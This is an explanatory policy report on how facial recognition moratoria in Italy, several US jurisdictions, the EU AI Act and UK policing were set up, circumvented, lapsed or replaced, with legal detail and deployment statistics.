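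Most police work fell outside the suspension, so for the police the law worked more like a licensing rule than a moratorium. They could use facial recognition to prevent or prosecute crimes if the Data Protection Authority, Italy's privacy regulator, gave a favourable opinion. Courts and prosecutors did not need one.

The regulator had already shown that it might refuse. Earlier in 2021, it declared a police system called Sari Real Time unlawful, as Biometric Update reported in *Real-time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority*. The system's cameras would have scanned every face in a chosen area and compared each one with a government database, which the regulator considered indiscriminate mass surveillance.

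In November 2022 the regulator investigated the city of Lecce over its plan to install facial recognition. It also halted a plan in Arezzo to give police infrared glasses that could read number plates at night. Parliament had enacted the moratorium a year earlier, although EPIC's *Italy Institutes Partial Moratorium on Facial Recognition* (2022) says the regulator imposed it in November 2022.

In 2023 Italy's parliament moved the moratorium's expiry date to 31 December 2025. That date passed without a new law, so the moratorium lapsed. Councils and shops still needed a legal basis to scan faces, because general data protection law required one for processing biometric data.

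### The cameras at Rome's Olympic Stadium

Italy's moratorium largely exempted the Interior Ministry, which used the best-documented Italian facial recognition system of those years. *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome's Olympic Stadium* (Rijtano, 2026) describes the system, which was in use from 2021 to 2025. Whenever it was on, cameras at the entrances took seven photographs of each spectator. The system stored them for seven days with the person's name, date and place of birth, and seat. After a crime, an operator could upload a picture of a suspect, and the software would return the most similar faces in the crowd.

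The inspection records do not show when the software turned the photographs into biometric templates. If it did so at the gate, the ministry had a temporary biometric database of every spectator, including those with no link to any violence. If it did so only after a crime, the ministry had a large collection of photographs that could be converted later. The regulator had approved a stadium system in 2016, but under older law. According to an anonymous source, that version did not create templates of everyone in advance.

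The regulator did not inspect the new system until August 2024, three years after its installation and a year after Rijtano's outlet, IrpiMedia, had reported on it. At a second inspection in January 2025, officials found stored images of everyone who had attended two recent Lazio matches. In March, Interior Minister Matteo Piantedosi told the Senate that the system complied with privacy rules. He was answering Filippo Sensi, who had earlier campaigned for the moratorium in the lower house.

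On 28 May 2025 the regulator sent the ministry an email marked "extremely urgent", objecting to the cameras' use "in the continued absence of an adequate legal basis" and asking the ministry to suspend them. The ministry switched the software off the next day. One email stopped a system that had run for four years, so the regulator evidently had the power to act sooner but had not used it.

The software was still off in early September 2026, more than eight months after the moratorium expired. The regulator had objected that there was no legal basis for using it, and the moratorium's expiry did not create one.

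### The decree that lets police restart

On 24 June 2026, the government sent parliament a draft decree on police use of AI (Camera dei Deputati, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026). The decree applies the EU's AI Act, which prohibits police from identifying people live in public places except in narrow cases. An anonymous source told Rijtano that the decree was also meant to provide the legal basis that was missing at the stadium. The Council of Ministers approved a revised version on 4 August, and it took effect on 30 September, according to Zazoom's *Da oggi la Polizia può usare le telecamere IA* (2026). McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, reported the start of live use the following day.

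Article 8 covers live identification for prevention. As Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) explains, police may use it against a specific and serious threat, such as a terrorist attack, or to look for missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* sets out the procedure in the version approved in August:

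- **Who requests it.** The chief of police, a provincial commander of the Carabinieri or the Guardia di Finanza (Italy's two militarised police forces), or the head of a central police service.
- **Who authorises it.** The public prosecutor in the district capital, who must define the area and specify the people sought.
- **For how long.** No longer than necessary and at most 15 days, which the prosecutor may extend by another 15 with written reasons.
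- **What faces it may search for.** Only those in a database built for that particular purpose.

In urgent cases, police can start after notifying the prosecutor, even orally. They then have 24 hours to apply for authorisation, and the prosecutor has another 24 to decide. A system could therefore scan a square for two days before anyone outside the police had approved it. If the prosecutor refuses, police must stop and delete the data.

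Critics object that a prosecutor is not a neutral judge. Il Post notes that in other parts of Italian criminal procedure, a judge for preliminary investigations gives this kind of authorisation, because the prosecutor represents one side of the case. The government can answer that the AI Act accepts a "judicial authority" and that Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary. But according to noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), even some members of the governing majority had wanted a judge to give the authorisation.

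The decree does send live identification in criminal investigations to a judge. This is odd because police face a more independent check when investigating a crime than when trying to prevent one, even though the grounds for suspicion are likely to be weakest in prevention.

The regulator backed the draft with conditions in its opinion of 14 July. The draft required police to delete data they collected without valid authorisation, except data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis", but it did not list those other bases. The regulator warned that such a vague exception would substantially weaken existing safeguards, and one of its conditions was that the law set out precise cases. The August version still lacked them, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

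Article 10, on searching recorded images after a crime, caused a bigger dispute. Under the first draft, cameras at events such as football matches, concerts and demonstrations would have automatically converted every face into biometric data and kept it for seven days. The regulator concluded that this broke the AI Act, which permits targeted searches for suspects. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) reports that the regulator also considered the list of possible locations too broad. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, warned of mass collection of biometric data. A European Commission spokesperson said the EU did not want AI to monitor people's daily movements in public.

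The government then revised the decree so that the software may create biometric data only after a crime. Cameras may still photograph everyone at such an event, and police may keep the pictures for seven days, or longer if an investigation is open. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition and beyond* adds that the revised decree requires a prosecutor's review and sets minimum requirements for the reference database. The decree also forbids databases built by scraping photographs from the web.

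The new sequence makes more difference legally than in practice. Software can convert a folder of photographs quickly, so spectators depend on police obeying the rule and on someone checking the system's logs. The photographs, stored for seven days, closely resemble what the ministry kept at the Olympic Stadium.

The Digital Human Rights Network, a coalition that includes Amnesty International Italy, told Rijtano that stadiums had served as testing grounds for surveillance that would now move to public squares. It pointed to a 2014 test at the same stadium. At a trade fair in 2026, a manager from the surveillance company Sio said the test had identified 22,000 people to find five targets. A spokesperson for Sio's parent group denied that anyone had identified the whole crowd, saying the software only compared people with those the authorities had flagged. By that account, the software still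 analysed thousands of other people's faces to find the five.

Italy's parliament had promised a general law on facial recognition in public places. The decree mostly regulates the police, who were already exempt from the moratorium. Councils and shops, which the moratorium stopped from using the technology, are still waiting for the comprehensive rules that were supposed to end it.

### New York lets an official decide for schools

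New York's moratorium covered only schools, but it had the clearest procedure for ending. In January 2020 the Lockport school district, near Buffalo, switched on a $1.4 million facial recognition system to alert guards to people such as disgruntled former employees and sex offenders. The system could also look for certain weapons. According to Time, state education officials had let the district proceed on conditions, including that it put no students on the watchlist. The New York Civil Liberties Union sued the state's education department on behalf of two parents, and the district stopped using the system later that year.

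The state law that took effect on 22 December 2020 barred public, private and charter schools from buying or using any biometric technology, including fingerprint scanners. *Update on the Commissioner of Education’s Determination* (Moreira and Fallon, 2023) describes exceptions for uses that education law required and for identifying employees who had consented. The prohibition would last until at least 1 July 2022 and until the state's Education Commissioner authorised the technology, so it could not expire just because officials were late.

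Before the commissioner could decide, the law required the state's Office of Information Technology Services to study the subject, hold public hearings and seek the views of teachers, parents, school administrators and experts in safety, privacy and civil rights. The office finished its report in August 2023, more than a year after the earliest date the moratorium could have ended. The New York State Education Department's *State Education Department Statement* (2023) announced that the commissioner would use the report to make her decision.

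The study weighed the technology's benefits and risks using existing research, consultation and legal analysis, rather than a controlled trial in schools. It examined what data schools might collect, store and share about children, and whether using biometrics without parents' consent could conflict with the federal law on student records. It also warned that false matches may be more common for several groups, including children, who make up most of the people in a school.

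The office also doubted that the technology would prevent shootings. It cited a finding by the Violence Project, a research group, that 70 per cent of school shooters between 1980 and 2019 were current students at the school. The system would not flag such a student unless staff had already recognised a threat and added them to the watchlist. Lockport was not allowed to add students, so its system could not have flagged the most common type of attacker. The office concluded that the risks "may outweigh the benefits" and that facial recognition might offer only the appearance of safety.

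Fingerprint scanning did better. The office considered it less risky and saw uses such as paying for school lunches and logging in to tablets.

On 27 September 2023 Commissioner Betty Rosa prohibited facial recognition in schools but allowed other biometric technology. Schools that want a fingerprint scanner have to consider privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views. Schools that had bought facial recognition with money from a state technology fund had to stop using it and certify that they had.

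The evidence behind this decision was limited. "May outweigh" is a cautious phrase, and a review of other people's studies cannot show how well a particular product would work at a particular school. The procedure was still better than leaving schools to apply a vague standard. It let an official separate two technologies that the legislature had paused together, and a public report explained why they were treated differently.

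### Three ways to restrict the police

California passed Assembly Bill 1215 in 2019. From January 2020, it barred police from using facial recognition and other biometric surveillance with body cameras or on their footage. The ban also covered cameras that officers carried, such as phones, so San Diego's police forces had to shut down a shared programme in which officers photographed people with mobile devices and searched for their faces. They had run more than 65,000 searches between 2016 and 2018. California's police could still use facial recognition on pictures from other sources, including shop cameras.

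The bill's sponsor, Phil Ting, had proposed a permanent ban, but lawmakers agreed to only three years. The law set no conditions for lifting the ban and required no study of the technology, so it expired automatically on 1 January 2023. A bill to remove the expiry date failed in the state senate in 2022. In 2023, the lower house passed a bill to revive the restriction, but the senate did not. Californians were left with city ordinances and the policies of manufacturers such as Axon.

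Vermont's 2020 moratorium, by contrast, has no expiry date. Act 166 bars police from using facial recognition, or information obtained with it, until the legislature authorises its use. Police may still use it where the state's drone law would permit it, which generally requires a warrant or an emergency.

In 2021 the legislature added an exception for investigations of child sexual exploitation. Police must already have an image of a suspected victim or offender, and they may search only electronic media lawfully seized in that investigation. Lawmakers allowed one use for which the case was strong and kept the rest of the pause, without having to decide whether the technology was safe in general.

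In 2021 Virginia's legislature prohibited local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless a statute expressly authorised it. The prohibition took effect on 1 July 2021, and a new statute replaced it on 1 July 2022. Police may now use the technology for listed purposes, including identifying someone they reasonably suspect of a crime, but they may not use it to track an identified person through public spaces in real time. A match cannot help to establish probable cause for a warrant, though a defendant can use one as evidence of innocence.

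Under the 2022 statute, a state purchasing office can approve only algorithms tested by NIST that achieve "at least 98 percent true positives" on a relevant set of images. The algorithms must also show minimal variation in performance by race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender. Suppliers have to provide new test results every year.

This standard is easier to check than Bachelet's "absence of significant accuracy issues", but it limits misses rather than false matches. Software could find 98 of every 100 people who are in the database and still suggest an innocent person whenever the real suspect is not in it. The law sets no numerical limit on false matches. Its requirement of minimal variation between groups may help, but it does not define "minimal".

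### Getting around city bans

American cities passed many of the early prohibitions, beginning with San Francisco in 2019. These laws bound only each city's own police, and officers soon got around them through neighboring departments. Douglas MacMillan of the *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that Austin police had received results from at least 13 searches since their city restricted the technology in 2020, and that an officer in nearby Leander, Texas, had run searches for them. One Austin officer replied to a set of pictures with "That's him!", and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault.

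San Francisco police asked other agencies to run at least five facial recognition searches, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman acknowledged the requests had broken the city's rules, but the department faced no penalty. The ordinance covered both officers' own use of facial recognition and information they obtained from others' use of it, so the problem was enforcement rather than drafting.

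These numbers are small for large police forces, which is consistent with the bans having prevented most searches. But reporters could count only requests that left a written record, and a request made by phone may leave nothing for a journalist or city council to find.

New Orleans reversed its ban and then broke the rules that replaced it. The city council prohibited facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, as killings rose, it voted to let police request searches for suspects in violent crimes, with regular reports to the council. Politico examined the first year of records in 2023 and found 15 completed requests, 14 of them concerning Black suspects. Nine produced no match, and three of the six matches were wrong.

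Police also left a much larger operation out of their required reports to the council. The *Washington Post* revealed in May 2025 that Project NOLA, a private non-profit, had been scanning faces through more than 200 cameras and sending live alerts to officers' phones. The alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests since early 2023. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025, after the reporters had begun asking questions, to check whether they complied with the ordinance.

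The New Orleans rules were designed for police requests to search for a particular face. Project NOLA instead watched the streets and contacted the police itself. This arrangement is hard to control unless a law covers information from outsiders and someone checks the police's reports against their arrest records.

### What dates, officials and legislatures produced

| Pause | How it could end | What happened |
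|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2021 | A new law, or a fixed date | Extended once; lapsed at the end of 2025; decree for police in 2026 |
| New York schools, 2020 | A study, then the Education Commissioner's decision | Facial recognition banned in 2023; other biometrics allowed |
| California body cameras, 2019 | A fixed date | Lapsed in 2023 with no replacement |
| Vermont police, 2020 | An act of the legislature | One narrow exception in 2021 |
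| Virginia local police, 2021 | An act of the legislature | Replaced by detailed permission in 2022 |
| New Orleans, 2020 | A vote of the city council | Permission for violent crimes in 2022, which police exceeded |

Fixed expiry dates did not produce safeguards by themselves. California's moratorium expired without police having to show that any safeguards were in place, and Italy's parliament extended its deadline once and then missed it. The rules Italy eventually wrote owe more to the AI Act and the regulator's objections than to the moratorium's expiry.

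Rosa, the New York official, made the most carefully judged decision, but she did so under favourable conditions. She did not run the schools' cameras or answer for catching criminals, so she had little to lose by refusing. An interior minister with the same power would have had much stronger reasons to say yes. Her department had earlier approved Lockport's system, which shows that the same institution can reach a different answer when a law requires it to wait for a study.

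Vermont's legislature changed the rule for one use of facial recognition, while Virginia's replaced its whole prohibition within a year. Neither had set a condition for lifting its prohibition, so each could decide how much evidence was enough. Any change required a new law, and so a public vote in the legislature, but police could win that vote because crime had risen or a particular case was compelling, even if the technology had not improved.

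## The European Union: from a proposed ban to a prohibition with exceptions

When Italy's parliament passed its moratorium in December 2021, EU lawmakers were already negotiating the AI Act, a law on AI for the whole bloc. Between 2020 and 2023, EU institutions considered a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places, a conditional moratorium and a permanent ban. None became law. The AI Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, but each national government may allow it for three purposes.

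### The temporary ban that the Commission dropped

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, considered a pause in a draft white paper that leaked in January 2020. Eurasia Review's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI 'White Paper'* quotes the passage. The pause would have barred public and private bodies from using facial recognition in public spaces "for a definite period (e.g. 3–5 years)" while experts developed "a sound methodology for assessing the impacts" and ways to manage the risks. MIT Technology Review noted that the draft exempted research and security projects but did not specify them.

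This pause would have ended after five years at most, even if nobody had produced the methodology it was meant to allow time for. The exemption for security projects might also have covered much of what police wanted to do.

*European Union Contemplates Banning Facial Recognition For Three To Five Years* (Samsel, 2020) reports that the draft called the ban a "far-reaching measure" that could hold back the technology. The Commission left the ban out of the final white paper, published on 19 February 2020, and promised a public debate on which circumstances, if any, could justify remote biometric identification in public places.

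In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its slides, published by the Council of the EU, listed three "absolute" prohibitions, including social scoring by public authorities, and listed live identification by police separately. The proposal would still have let police use live identification to look for victims, prevent attacks and find people suspected of any of 32 types of offence, if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years.

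### A general ban, a moratorium and a full ban

The EU's data protection bodies wanted to go much further. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. In their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), they called for a general ban on AI that recognises faces, gait, voices or other human features in public places, "in any context". The ban would have covered shops as well as police, and they set no condition for lifting it.

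The two bodies considered the Commission's exceptions flawed. They argued that a camera system may process everyone in a railway station to find a few people, and that this is just as intrusive whatever the purpose. Identifying people later from recordings is not necessarily safer, they argued, because police can use it to identify protesters, which can also deter people from protesting. They also predicted that the number of suspects would almost always be "high enough" to justify running the systems continuously.

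Members of the European Parliament, the EU's directly elected chamber, preferred a moratorium at first. In January 2021 they had asked the Commission to assess the consequences of one and then consider it, according to Biometric Update's *New European Parliament guidelines for AI and facial recognition invite moratorium consideration*. On 6 October they called for it outright, by 377 votes to 248 with 62 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021) asked for a halt to police facial recognition systems that identify people, except to identify victims of crime, until:

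1. the technical standards fully comply with fundamental rights;
2. the results are neither biased nor discriminatory;
3. the law provides strict safeguards against misuse, along with strict democratic control and oversight;
4. there is "empirical evidence of the necessity and proportionality" of deploying the technology.

The fourth condition required evidence that police needed facial recognition, which Bachelet's list from three weeks earlier did not. A perfectly accurate system could fail this test if ordinary detective work would have found the same suspects. The moratorium was also broader than her pause on recognition in public spaces, because it covered police searches of any photograph, wherever it was taken.

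Parliament did not say who could lift the moratorium on facial recognition. Elsewhere in the resolution, it called for an independent authority to audit police AI regularly and publish the results, and that authority would have been a suitable choice. Parliament also asked for a permanent prohibition on recognising people in public by their gait, voice or other features. Police could therefore have regained facial recognition, the tool they used most, but not the less common recognition tools.

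The resolution was not legislation. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament votes in favor of banning the use of facial recognition* explains that the Commission had three months to propose a law or say why it would not. The Commission had already put its proposal for the AI Act before Parliament, so any ban would be decided in the negotiations on that act.

In June 2023 Parliament adopted a negotiating position on the Act that called for a full ban on live biometric identification in public places, without the conditions of 2021. The position would still have let police search recordings in serious cases with a court's approval.

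### What governments wanted and what they traded

Parliament could not pass the law without the agreement of the Council, where national ministers vote. According to the criminal law journal eucrim, the Council's position was close to the Commission's proposal, and some governments wanted a separate law for police AI. Governments also wanted the law to allow some predictive policing, which uses data to predict crimes or who will commit them.

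By November 2023, Parliament was seriously considering allowing limited live identification in exchange for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. Negotiators reached a deal in December after a three-day session. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* quoted Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, as saying "the effort was worth it".

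Governments kept their exceptions for live identification, though for a shorter list of crimes. Parliament obtained other prohibitions, several of which still allow some police uses. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the web, as Clearview did. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons, but police may use it for this purpose. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person, though they may use it to support an assessment already based on verifiable facts. The negotiators met in private, so outsiders cannot tell which concessions were traded for which.

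### What Article 5 allows

The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(h) of the Act covers only systems that are remote, work in real time, operate in a publicly accessible space and serve law enforcement. A shop that scans customers' faces on its own behalf is outside the prohibition, though data protection law still applies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text, in which police may use live identification only where "strictly necessary" for one of three objectives:

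- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- locating or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

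Annex II lists 16 types of offence, half as many as the Commission proposed. They include terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping and armed robbery, but also environmental crime.

Under Article 5(5), these exceptions apply only in countries that pass a national law allowing them. The law must specify which objectives and offences it covers and how police apply for approval. The government must send these rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them. It may also choose stricter rules or allow no live identification at all.

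Article 5(2) requires police to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database before using it. Under Article 5(3), a judicial or independent administrative authority must then approve each use. Article 5(4) requires police to notify the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and the data protection authority of each use. Those authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes totals without sensitive operational details.

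Companies that break Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the prohibition on live identification applies mostly to police forces, and each country decides whether to fine its public authorities.

### A police request, step by step

Suppose police in a country that allows all three uses are looking for a man suspected of kidnapping. An informant says the suspect will pass through the main railway station on Friday afternoon.

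The police first check that their national law covers kidnapping and that the maximum sentence is at least four years. They must also have an impact assessment for the system. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the assessment describes how long and how often police will use the system, whom it will affect, the risks to them, and how staff will supervise it and reduce those risks.

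The police then ask a judge for permission to search for this man at this station from noon to midnight. The judge must be satisfied, based on "objective evidence or clear indications", that the search is necessary and proportionate. The judge must also weigh the harm that might follow without the search against the consequences of the search for everyone in the station. A request to scan every station in the city for a month because he might be nearby should fail.

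If the judge agrees, the software may compare 60,000 passengers with one photograph. The legal requirement to target a specific person also keeps false alarms rare, because their number grows with the size of the watchlist. At one false match per million comparisons, a search for one person has about a 6 per cent chance of producing any false alarm, while a search for 5,000 wanted people among the same passengers would produce about 300.

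Officers may not arrest the man on the basis of the system's alert alone. The Future of Privacy Forum connects this rule to the Act's human oversight requirements, under which two trained people must separately confirm a match. However, those requirements are part of the rules for high-risk AI, which lawmakers have postponed until December 2027.

If the informant calls when the man is already at the station, police can start at once and request authorisation within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if the judge refuses, as under Italy's decree. They may also register the system afterwards, but the Act has no similar exception for the impact assessment.

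Police cannot use live identification to find a shoplifter, according to Commission guidelines described in Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. They also cannot leave cameras running in a shopping mall to look for wanted people in general, which the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, gives as an example of a prohibited use in *Prohibited practices*.

### Searching recordings

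Police could still look for the shoplifter in recorded footage. Lawmakers classified these searches as high-risk instead of prohibiting them, and the rules in the European Commission's *Article 26* are much lighter.

| | Live identification | Searches of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | 16 serious types | Any criminal offence |
| National law | Must expressly allow it | May add restrictions |
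| Authorisation | Before use; in urgent cases, police must apply within 24 hours | Police must apply before use or within 48 hours |
| Main exception | None beyond urgent cases | First identification of a potential suspect |
| Applies from | February 2025 | December 2027 |

The exception for first identification is large, because police who run a picture of an unknown thief against a database of photographs are usually trying to identify a suspect for the first time. They need no authorisation under Article 26 if they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. When negotiators announced their deal in December 2023, Biometric Update reported that these searches would be allowed only for serious crimes, but the final text says "a criminal offence".

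Police may not run untargeted searches of recordings with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. They must document each use and report annually. The data protection bodies' objection still applies because a person who attends a protest may fear being identified the following week as much as on the day. The Act treats "limited short delays" as real time so that police cannot avoid the prohibition by waiting a few minutes, but it does not specify how old footage must be to count as a recording.

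EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* that countries must update their laws before police may search recordings. It had expected the new rules to apply from around mid-2026. They now start on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

### Which countries have opted in

Italy is the clearest case of a country that has opted in to live identification, through the decree that took effect on 30 September 2026. Other governments may have opted in too, but no complete official list appears to be public.

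By default, police may not use real-time biometric identification. The European Commission's *Recital 37* confirms that governments may allow it for all three objectives, some, or none. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (December 2024) noted that Italy, the Netherlands and many other countries had no specific law on police use of biometric data. They had only copied the general wording of an EU directive into national law, which is not a sufficient legal basis.

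In 2025 Hungary passed a law allowing facial recognition to monitor Pride events. Legal experts consider this use prohibited, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. Attending a march is not among the Annex II offences for which the Act allows an exception. A group of 31 digital rights organisations raised the law in an open letter to the Commission. Many member states had also missed the deadline to designate a national regulator, which left nobody clearly responsible for enforcing the Act in those countries.

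Denmark and Ireland are largely outside the prohibition because they have special arrangements for EU rules on policing and criminal justice. Their police therefore do not need to opt in.

### Obligations for other high-risk AI

Bachelet had wanted to pause the sale and use of all high-risk AI until adequate safeguards existed. The AI Act instead allows both, subject to obligations. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, including those in hiring, education, credit decisions, policing and critical infrastructure.

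Providers of these systems have to assess and reduce risks, check their data for likely biases, and test the systems before sale. Users have to keep the systems' logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee them. If users have reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the regulator. This suspension is the closest the high-risk rules come to a pause, but it applies to one system after a problem appears.

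The Act sets no general minimum accuracy, but testing must use measures and thresholds defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. Most providers of Annex III systems check their own compliance, although the data protection bodies had wanted an independent assessment before sale. A provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must then document its reasons and register the system.

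These obligations were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them until the technical standards for complying with them were ready. The obligations would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were available, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest. This was in effect a moratorium on the safeguards, with a condition for lifting it, an authority to decide when the condition was met, and an expiry date. Neither Parliament's resolution nor Bachelet's call had included all three for a pause on the technology itself.

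Parliament and the Council replaced that mechanism with fixed delays, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The obligations for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. Those for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the standards may not be ready by then. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

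Lawmakers left the prohibition on live identification unchanged and added two more, on AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The new prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026. National Law Review therefore warns against treating the amendment as a broad pause on AI regulation.

### A moratorium fulfilled or a ban hollowed out?

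The Act has a rule for each of Parliament's four conditions from 2021, but police no longer have to meet all four before using the technology.

| Parliament's condition | Closest rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards comply with fundamental rights | Providers manage risks and test against predefined thresholds | December 2027 |
| Results are not biased or discriminatory | Providers look for likely biases and take "appropriate measures" | December 2027 |
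| Strict legal safeguards and democratic oversight | National law, impact assessment, authorisation and annual reports | February 2025 |
| Evidence that deployment is necessary and proportionate | A judge or independent authority decides on each use | February 2025 |

The fourth condition changed the most. Parliament wanted evidence to justify deploying facial recognition at all, but under the Act, a judge can approve a search for a kidnapper without any study of whether the technology helps police solve crimes.

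One can still read the Act as fulfilling the purpose of the proposed moratorium. In its 2020 draft, the Commission wanted time to work out how to assess and manage the risks, and lawmakers later wrote such a procedure into law. The Future of Privacy Forum also views the Act favourably, concluding that the overlapping limits are "a feature, not a bug" and that outsiders will closely oversee the few permitted uses.

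Critics say negotiators left the ban with little substance. One EU lawmaker called the loopholes an attack on civil rights, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack on civil rights*. A Verfassungsblog analysis subtitled "Much ado about nothing?" warned that the Act may legitimise searches for people who are not formally suspects, because the word "targeted" is vague.

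The claim that the moratorium was fulfilled is weakest on the technical conditions. Parliament had wanted problems with testing and bias solved before police used live identification, but Italian police began using it about fourteen months before the high-risk requirements on testing and bias are due to apply.

The critics are right that the Act falls well short of the ban Parliament voted for in 2023. However, no EU law had expressly prohibited live facial recognition by police before February 2025. In a country that has not opted in, the Act works much like Vermont's moratorium, because police must wait for lawmakers to authorise the technology. The Act also gave Italy's government a template for permitting live facial recognition.

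In countries that opt in, much depends on how strictly judges review requests. The annual reports must include the number of decisions on requests and their results. A high approval rate could mean either that judges approve almost anything or that police apply only when they have a strong case.

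## Britain: police use first, a statute later

Britain left the EU in 2020, so the AI Act does not bind its police. England and Wales never adopted a moratorium like those in Italy and Vermont. Ministers rejected several calls for one, and police scanned millions of faces before the government promised a specific law in November 2026.

### What the Bridges judgment found unlawful

South Wales Police began testing live facial recognition in 2017. The force's watchlists held 400 to 800 people. The software deleted faces that matched nobody. When it found a match, an officer compared the two pictures and decided whether to act. The force scanned roughly 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments over two years.

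Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, had twice been near the cameras without being on a watchlist. He sued and lost in 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal, in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), unanimously found for him on three points:

- Officers had too much discretion, because no clear guidance covered where they could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. The interference with privacy was therefore not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires.
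- The force had written its data protection impact assessment on the mistaken assumption that the system did not infringe the right to privacy.
- The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges added that they had seen no clear evidence that it was.

The court rejected Bridges's further argument that the scanning was disproportionate, because it considered the potential benefits great and the effect on him minor. Police could therefore return to live facial recognition by writing clearer rules, redoing the assessment and checking for bias. The court issued only a declaration and appointed nobody to confirm that they had done so. A force could decide for itself that it had fixed the problems, and challenging that decision would take another lawsuit.

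South Wales Police largely stopped live deployments after the judgment and announced their return in 2023. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, had restarted by early 2022.

### The moratorium that ministers did not adopt

In June 2022, the barrister Matthew Ryder proposed a firmer condition in *The Ryder Review*, a legal review of the rules on biometric data in England and Wales (Ryder, 2022). He wrote it for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI. The review called for a new statute and a legally binding code of practice for live facial recognition. According to Say, in *Ryder Review recommends new governance regime for biometrics*, police would suspend use of the technology until these were in place.

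This condition for lifting the pause was easy to verify. Ryder also proposed an ethics board that would publish its advice on planned uses. A public body that went against the advice would have to publish its reasons within 14 days, Computer Weekly reported. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself wanted a wider pause, one that also covered public services' use of biometrics to sort people into categories. The institute's George King said that pause would last "until comprehensive legislation is passed".

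Tony Porter, a former Surveillance Camera Commissioner, opposed the moratorium. He thought it unethical to leave the technology unused when it could save lives and protect children from traffickers, and he warned that "legislation can take years to enact" (quoted in Jacques, 2022, *'Unethical' not to use LFR as a force for good*). The government did not adopt the moratorium and maintained that existing law was sufficient.

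Porter was right about the delay, since Parliament still has no bill more than four years later. This supports his fear that a pause would have dragged on as much as it supports Ryder's fear that police would otherwise operate for years without a specific law.

### Three million faces in a year

The Metropolitan Police says it made 540 arrests with live facial recognition in 2024. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from about 200 deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. By April 2026, total arrests since the start of 2024 had passed 2,100, and police had charged or cautioned more than 1,400 people, according to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

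| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | 10 |
| Met fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 173 | Not given |
| British Transport Police trial in London, 2026 | Over 500,000 | None directly | 1 |

The number of faces is larger than the number of people, because the system counts a commuter again on each journey past the cameras.

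Ten false alerts among three million faces is a rate of about one in 300,000. For an officer deciding whether to stop someone, the share of alerts that are wrong matters more. The Met's system produced about 2,000 alerts that year, so roughly one in 200 was false. None of the ten led to an arrest, and police did not stop four of the people misidentified, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

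Eight of the ten were Black. If half the people scanned had been Black and the system had treated all groups alike, eight or more of the ten would be Black about 5 per cent of the time. Only 13.5 per cent of Londoners are Black, though the share is higher in some areas where the Met uses the cameras. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the software need not be the only cause. The make-up of the watchlist could produce the same pattern, as in Grother's example.

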